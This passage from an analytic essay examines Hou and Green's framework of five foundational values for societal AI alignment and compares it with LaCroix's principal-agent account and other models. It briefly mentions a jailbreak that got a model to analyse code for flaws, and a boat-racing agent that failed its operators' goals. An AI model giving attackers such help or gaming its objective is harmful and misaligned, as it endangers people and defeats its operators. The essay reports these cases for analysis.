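|---|---|---|
| Survival | People need food, shelter, health and protection from disasters | 4: poverty, hunger, health, water |
| Sustainable intergenerational existence | People die, so they must have children and leave them a livable environment | 5: energy, consumption, climate, oceans, land |
| Society | Nobody can survive entirely alone | 7: gender equality, work, industry, inequality, cities, peace and justice, partnerships |
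| Education | Humans have few detailed instincts and must teach their culture to the young | 1: education |
| Truth | People must know enough about reality to stay alive | 0 |

These five values apply to groups, so an individual may remain childless or die in a war to protect others, as long as people collectively act on all five. But Hou and Green want a powerful AI system to be aligned with all five, because it could affect the whole species.

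Hou and Green say that the number of goals under a value doesn't show how important it is, and that every UN goal depends on truth because governments have to measure their progress. The sorting is still weak evidence, because a heading as broad as "society" can hold almost anything, from gender equality to infrastructure. Hou and Green also sort the published principles of Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, and conclude that companies implicitly support all five values. They found no principle to put under education, and suggest that this is because companies take educated workers for granted.

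Hou and Green find further support in philosophy. Aristotle wrote that male and female unite so that the race may continue, that man is by nature a political animal, and that all men by nature desire to know. Confucius praised family life, social order and devotion to learning. Neither offers much support for survival. Hou and Green acknowledge that Aristotle, who thought humanity had always existed and always would, had no reason to argue that it should. Their main source on survival is Hans Jonas, a twentieth-century philosopher who held that humankind has a duty to go on existing. Jonas put this duty before Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that people should act only on rules they could will everyone to follow, because no one can follow that principle unless people exist.

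The closest match is the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. Hou and Green find all five values in a single passage of his, which goes from preserving one's life, to having and educating children, to knowing the truth and living in society. Aquinas belongs to the natural law tradition, which derives morality from the goods that human nature inclines people to seek. Green knew this tradition well and, in *Catholic Thomistic Natural Law and Terrence Deacon's Incomplete Nature* (2014), looked for a way to reconcile it with modern science. The framework paper's question about humanity's purpose already followed much the same list, so the list quite possibly came from Aquinas.

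### Is a precondition of valuing a duty?

Hou and Green defend each of the five values by *reductio ad absurdum*, arguing that rejecting it leads to an absurdity, because they don't want the values to rest on authority. For example, if someone who values human extinction got what they wanted, nobody would be left to value anything, since humans are the only organisms known to make moral evaluations. Hou and Green call it a contradiction to value the end of all valuing.

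They argue that rejecting any of the other values leads to extinction too. A generation that ruins its environment or raises no children will be the last. People who choose complete isolation lose the division of labor and the supply chains that keep them alive. People who seek falsehood will drink poison or walk off cliffs.

Valuing the end of valuing is strange, but it isn't a contradiction. A committee can vote to dissolve itself, and the vote is valid even though no more votes will follow. Hou and Green also test each value only against its opposite, so their argument doesn't apply to someone who gives no weight to education but doesn't want people to be ignorant either.

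The larger gap is that the argument doesn't get from a precondition to a duty. At most, it shows that human valuing requires living humans. Valuing also requires oxygen, and oxygen is not a moral value. To derive a duty, Hou and Green need another premise, that valuing ought to continue. Others in the natural law tradition have seen the need for such a step. According to *Germain Grisez's Natural Law Theory* (1989), a doctoral dissertation, Grisez first lists basic human goods that are not yet moral, then adds a "first principle of morality" to explain how people should choose among them. Jonas's duty to exist would supply the missing premise, but it is itself a moral claim that the reductio doesn't prove.

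This may matter little in practice, since nearly everyone wants humanity to continue and so has good reason to care about all five values. A more serious problem is that survival requires so little. Hou and Green acknowledge that our ancestors knew enough to stay alive while lacking many theoretical truths. Societies have lasted for centuries with slavery, and with schooling for only a few. An oppressive autocracy that fed its people, raised children and taught them what they needed to know could satisfy the minimal version of all five values, even though Hou and Green warn about this kind of government in the appendix. They say that the values can also support human flourishing if people interpret them more generously. They may be right, but humanity would survive without the generous version, so the reductio does not support it.

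### From a value to a rule for training

Developers often try to make language models helpful, honest and harmless. Hou and Green ask what a model should be harmless *to*, and answer in steps:

1. Start with the five foundational values.
2. Define "harmless" as not threatening any of them.
3. Derive practical principles from that definition, and from those derive rules for specific situations, of the form "in X situation, do Y".
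4. Use the principles and rules in training. People can apply them when they compare a model's answers, or a model can judge answers against written principles, as in a method called Constitutional AI.

Hou and Green carry out the second step and leave the specific rules to organizations, which they say should develop careful procedures for writing them. The difficult choices begin when organizations write those rules. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak in June essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. A hospital's security staff may need that help, but an attacker could use the same information to break in. Either answering or refusing may threaten survival and society. The definition of "harmless" helps a developer see what is at stake, which improves on "do not do things that harm", but the developer still has to choose the rule.

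Hou and Green offer one principle of priority, that "survival must precede flourishing." They mean mainly that people should work out how to survive AI before they ask how to flourish with it. The principle would have done little to settle the conflict in June, because both sides could appeal to survival. Hou and Green also don't rank the five values, which they describe as a network in which each depends on the others.

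### Objections that Hou and Green answer

Hou and Green openly accept that their theory is centered on humans. They say it could be extended by giving each species its own foundational values, but the question of who prevails would then arise again, because someone would have to decide which species' values come first when they conflict. They are also willing to consider that a conscious AI might have moral value, provided that this does not undercut the value of humans.

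Hou and Green are flexible about the number of values. The five could become three, if long-term survival and long-term social life included their short-term versions, or even one, as with Jonas's duty to exist. They keep five because surviving today and surviving for a thousand years are different tasks. They think any additional values would probably fit under the existing ones. This is reasonable, though hard to reconcile with their description of the five as "irreducible".

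Hou and Green are more troubled by differing interpretations. People will understand survival, society and truth in different and sometimes conflicting ways, and Hou and Green don't expect a consensus. They ask only for the minimum of consistency that lets humanity continue. They leave open whether AI can really be aligned at the global level, or in any group that includes people with conflicting views. Such groups include nations, companies and even families, which are at the framework's lowest level.

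## How does it compare with other accounts, and how has it been received?

Hou and Green's framework won a workshop award, but few other researchers appear to have used it. None seem to have published a critique, so the objections below come from rival accounts of alignment in society. Most of these accounts divide society differently but don't show that Hou and Green are wrong. LaCroix poses a more serious challenge in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), because people who agree on every value may still be unable to find out what an AI system is doing.

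### Who has used the framework?

According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, some visitors to the poster at the 2022 workshop asked questions that Hou and Green had also considered, which Hou took as a good sign. But little of this interest has appeared in print. Reis and La Cava (2025), in *Towards Integrated Alignment*, cite the paper only as one of four sources for a sentence about forms of misalignment, such as failures of truthfulness or safety. They also recommend working at several scales, but these are all within one AI system, from single neurons to the model's behavior.

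Hou and Green have made more use of the framework themselves. In *Foundational Moral Values*, they cite it to argue that alignment is "a global problem of the governance, development, deployment, and usage of AI". They also mention a "product level", for things like language models, inside the organizational level. The addition is sensible because the four levels contain only groups of people and have no obvious place for the AI system itself. But most of the paper is about the five foundational values, and they don't work through another case level by level.

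Hou returned to the theme in a lecture, "AI Alignment Through a Societal Lens", at the New York Academy of Sciences on 9 November 2023. Fetty (2023), in *Ethical Implications in the Development of AI*, reports that a key question in Hou's research is which values companies build into their products. This is nearly the same as one of the framework's questions for organizations. Fetty also mentions content moderation, but not the framework's four levels.

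The Markkula Center has not always used the framework when it could have. In July 2023 Skeet, who directs the Center's work on leadership ethics, wrote about alignment for the Center in *AI Alignment Takes us Toward a Global Ethic* without mentioning it. Skeet was encouraged that companies were writing similar lists of principles, and hoped this might lead to the global ethic that scholars and religious leaders had long sought. Hou and Green's levels would have helped here, because agreement among companies is agreement within one level and doesn't show that their users, or their users' governments, accept the same principles. Skeet does acknowledge that some places will resist the principles.

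### Other ways to divide up society

The idea of alignment at several scales was already around when Hou and Green published their framework. In a footnote, they cite almost 40 minutes of Max Tegmark's 1 July 2022 interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Tegmark worried that a machine that does what its owner wants is still dangerous if the owner, whether a person, a company or a country, has incentives that are bad for everyone else. Hou and Green wrote that they couldn't tell exactly how this "multiscale alignment" differed from their framework, because Tegmark did not seem to have published it. Tegmark appears to put more weight on incentives, while Hou and Green put more on values. This difference matters because a company can share the public's values and still be under commercial pressure to ignore them.

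Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit drew a simpler distinction in 2022, between direct and social alignment problems. An AI system has a direct problem if it fails to pursue its operator's goals, and a social problem if it harms other people while pursuing them. The boat-racing agent was a direct failure because it didn't do what its operators wanted. Social failures are like pollution from a factory, which economists call an externality because the harm falls on people outside the business. Better engineering helps with direct problems, but social problems need governance because the operator may have no reason to stop. Korinek and Balwit mainly contrast the operator with everyone else, so they say less than Hou and Green about which level of society should write the rules. But they explain more clearly how a company can harm the public with a system that works as the company intended.

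Choung, David and Seberger (2023) divide society into governments, corporations and citizens, connected by trust, which they break down into competence, integrity and benevolence. Unlike Hou and Green, they have no separate global level, but competence is a useful addition. Facebook had too few Burmese-speaking reviewers to moderate well in Myanmar, and good values alone would not have fixed that. But trust can be a misleading guide, because people can trust a company that is harming them.

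Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) come closest to Hou and Green's thesis in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They want to align AI systems and institutions together, because a system that perfectly serves the organization running it can still do harm if that organization's goals conflict with other people's. Gabriel, whose two-part division Hou and Green use, is a co-author. Edelman and colleagues say more than Hou and Green about how to represent values, proposing "thick models of value", structured descriptions that separate people's lasting values from their passing preferences. If such models work, they could fill a gap in Hou and Green's example by distinguishing what users click on from what they would want on reflection.

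### Levels of values instead of levels of people

Hou and Green's levels are made up of people and institutions, while some other researchers use levels to sort values. In *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 200 publications and sorted the values that AI agents should follow into three levels. The macro level contains universal ethical principles, the meso level contains the values of nations, cultures and industries, and the micro level contains the values of particular organizations. Higher levels constrain lower ones. Zeng and colleagues write from the perspective of developers and regulators, and explicitly exclude individual values.

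Hou and Green don't specify which level prevails in a conflict, but this ordering does. National values override a company's policy, and universal principles override both. But the ordering has no level for a user whose needs conflict with the company's policy. It also doesn't settle disputes in which both sides can appeal to a universal principle, as they could have in the dispute over Anthropic's models in June 2026. Zeng and colleagues describe human values as elastic and dependent on context, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed ranking.

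*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) distinguishes four layers: individual preferences, the norms of a situation, cultural patterns and broader normative baselines. It advises developers to make clear which layer they intend in their data, model and evaluation. Hou and Green's framework would be easier to use with a similar rule. Suppose a company pays people to rate how offensive a model's answers are. The ratings might reflect personal taste, local custom or moral judgment, and if nobody records which, the company may end up imposing one group's taste on everybody.

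*Scopes of Alignment* (2025) raises the question of how quickly an AI system's values should change, which Hou and Green don't ask. Its main example is an imaginary AI system for mental health counseling. In the United States, the system might adapt to each person and to new practices, while in China it might keep more consistently to established ones. Two countries could therefore disagree about the pace of change as well as about the values themselves.

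Examples like this can easily turn into stereotypes. Plenty of American patients presumably want a counselor who sticks to established methods. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* warns that frameworks describing whole populations offer only hypotheses about any individual user. Hou and Green could usefully add the same warning at the national level, where they say that a country's laws on content moderation typically express the cultural values of most of its citizens. Even when that is true, a company can learn little from those laws about the person using its product.

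### Alignment as delegation

LaCroix starts from a problem much older than AI. When one party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent), the agent may not do what the principal wants. Economists study this problem between employers and employees, or shareholders and managers. In their models, conflicting interests are neither necessary nor sufficient to cause it. An employer who knew everything the employee knew could in theory write a contract that made even a selfish employee work well. An employee who shared all the employer's aims could still do something the employer didn't want if each knew things the other didn't.

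LaCroix treats the AI system as the agent and says that misalignment can arise along three axes:

- **Objectives:** the measure that the system optimizes may be a poor substitute for what people want from it.
- **Information:** people may be unable to verify the system's results, observe how it works, or judge its abilities before they give it a task.
- **Principals:** people have different interests, and the system may serve some of them at the expense of others.

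Predictive policing involves all three. The police want to reduce crime, so they use a system to predict where it will happen and send officers there. Nobody can observe future crime, so the system learns from past arrests. But arrests reflect where the police have been at least as much as where the crimes were. More officers in a neighborhood make more arrests, so the system predicts more crime there and the police send still more officers. The residents suffer most from the error but have the least access to the system and the least power to correct it.

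LaCroix also argues that an improvement on one axis can make another worse. A company that consults more groups may find it harder to define a single objective, and if it collects more data to define the objective better, it may end up with a system that fewer people understand. This supports Hou and Green's water balloon comparison better than their own argument does, because it explains how a solution in one place can cause a problem in another. But it applies only to some solutions, so it doesn't show that misalignment must reappear elsewhere.

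Under LaCroix's scaling hypothesis, alignment becomes harder as systems become more general, are used in more settings and affect more kinds of people. LaCroix contrasts general-purpose models with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which has a narrow task and a clear measure of success. Hou and Green say their framework can be applied to many topics, from self-driving cars to criminal justice tools, but they don't say where it is most needed. If LaCroix is right, a company could reasonably spend little time on the global level for a protein model and a great deal on it for a chatbot.

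### Does the technical/normative split hide too much?

Hou and Green rely on Gabriel's distinction between how to build values into a system and which values to build in. LaCroix objects that both parts concern only the objectives axis, because the choice of values sets the objective and engineering tries to achieve it. LaCroix argues that alignment may not follow even when people have chosen the right values and specified them correctly, because they may still be unable to check the system or may have no say in how a company uses it. People who think of alignment in these two parts tend to overlook this possibility.

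This is partly unfair to the distinction. Gabriel's technical part includes making a system follow values *reliably*, so engineers who can't tell whether it does have not finished that part. LaCroix puts robustness and the oversight of complex systems on the information axis, but most AI researchers would call both technical problems.

The objection is much stronger when someone withholds information. For example, a company may withhold data about its ranking system from researchers because it has the power and a commercial reason to do so. This isn't an unsolved engineering problem, and it may not be a disagreement about values either, since the company and the researchers may both sincerely want a healthy public debate.

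Power causes a similar difficulty. The normative part can include the question of whose values ought to count, and Gabriel did ask who has the right to decide. But answering that question doesn't change whose values actually count. A police department could agree that residents should have a say in predictive policing and still not give them one.

LaCroix also doubts that "the values of humanity" could guide a system even if everyone had a say. The more people a system serves, the fewer preferences they all share, until only abstractions like justice and welfare are left, which are too vague to train a system on. The same objection probably applies to Hou and Green's five foundational values, since organizations still have to turn them into specific rules.

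One alternative, which Gabriel and Geoff Keeling developed in 2025, is to seek agreement on a fair procedure instead of on values. The proposals for court review and clearer standards after the June 2026 dispute take much the same approach. LaCroix thinks fair procedures can reduce conflict over authority but can't fix a bad measure or make an opaque system understandable. That seems right, since a judge reviewing the government's order would still have needed good evidence about how dangerous the jailbreak was.

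### Engagement ranking under both schemes

Engagement ranking involves all three of LaCroix's axes, but Hou and Green have questions that cover only two of them.

| Axis | Possible failure in engagement ranking | Where Hou and Green cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Likes and viewing time are a poor measure of what users would want on reflection | The question about how an organization measures success |
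| Information | Users, regulators and researchers can't see how a company ranks posts or check the effects | Nowhere |
| Principals | The company chooses the measure, and other people live with the results | The conflicts between levels, and the three goals for companies |

The information axis adds the most to Hou and Green's framework. Company secrecy is one reason the evidence on engagement ranking is still limited. Guess and colleagues needed Meta's cooperation to change people's feeds in 2020, and Piccardi and colleagues worked from outside X with a browser extension. Hou and Green include no question that would lead a reader to notice this secrecy, so two companies with identical values would look the same in their framework even if one were open and the other secretive.

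LaCroix's treatment of principals is less helpful. LaCroix uses "shareholders" to mean everyone directly involved in creating, deploying or profiting from an AI system, and counts regulators and ordinary users among them. "Stakeholders" are the people the system affects. The groups overlap, and LaCroix expects the most serious misalignment where they don't overlap. This fits the case of people in Myanmar who had never used Facebook but were endangered by hateful posts on it. But Hou and Green begin with a conflict between a company and its users, and LaCroix counts both as shareholders, along with the regulator who might settle the conflict.

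LaCroix also doesn't separate nations from other principals. Hou and Green can ask how American law affected a platform that people in Myanmar depended on. Someone using only LaCroix's three axes would see that those people had too little power, but not which government could have acted. LaCroix does list institutions that could help on each axis, such as liability rules for objectives, independent audits for information and public consultation for principals. Hou and Green's levels would help decide who should set them up.

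LaCroix goes too far in arguing that, for complex goals, nobody can measure misalignment even in principle. LaCroix reasons that a reliable way to measure the gap between engagement and what people really want would itself give us a better measure to optimize. But a platform could ask a sample of users each month whether they were glad of the time they had spent on it. Though imperfect and much too slow to rank individual posts, the survey could still show that engagement was a bad measure. So Hou and Green are right to ask companies about their metrics.

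Both schemes sort possible failures, but neither can show that engagement ranking polarizes anyone. Researchers still have to test that with experiments. Hou and Green's arrows from companies to users to nations are perhaps more likely to mislead, because they look like an explanation of what happened.

### How Hou and Green could reply

Hou and Green could fairly say they already agree with much of LaCroix's conclusion. They use Gabriel's distinction to introduce their topic, then write that alignment involves more than "the technology itself, how it is built, and the design methods". They also ask what powerful nations and corporations should give up. So they don't assume that a system will be aligned once engineers build the right values into it.

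Hou and Green could then deal with information by asking, at each level, what people can find out about the system and who can refuse to tell them. Users might ask why a post appeared in their feeds. A company would ask whether it can predict what a new ranking system will do to its users, and a legislature whether its regulators can inspect that system. At the global level, researchers in poor countries might ask for the same data that researchers in Europe get. Hou and Green would have to accept that people at one level can fail people at another even when their values agree, but they could keep the rest of the framework.

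Hou and Green would find it harder to accept that complete alignment is impossible, since they write about what it would take for AI to be "truly" aligned. LaCroix considers it incoherent to call a sufficiently complex system aligned for everyone, and asks instead whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up. Hou and Green could retreat to their weaker thesis, that values at different levels need only be compatible enough for people to live together, but they would still have to say for whom an arrangement is good enough.
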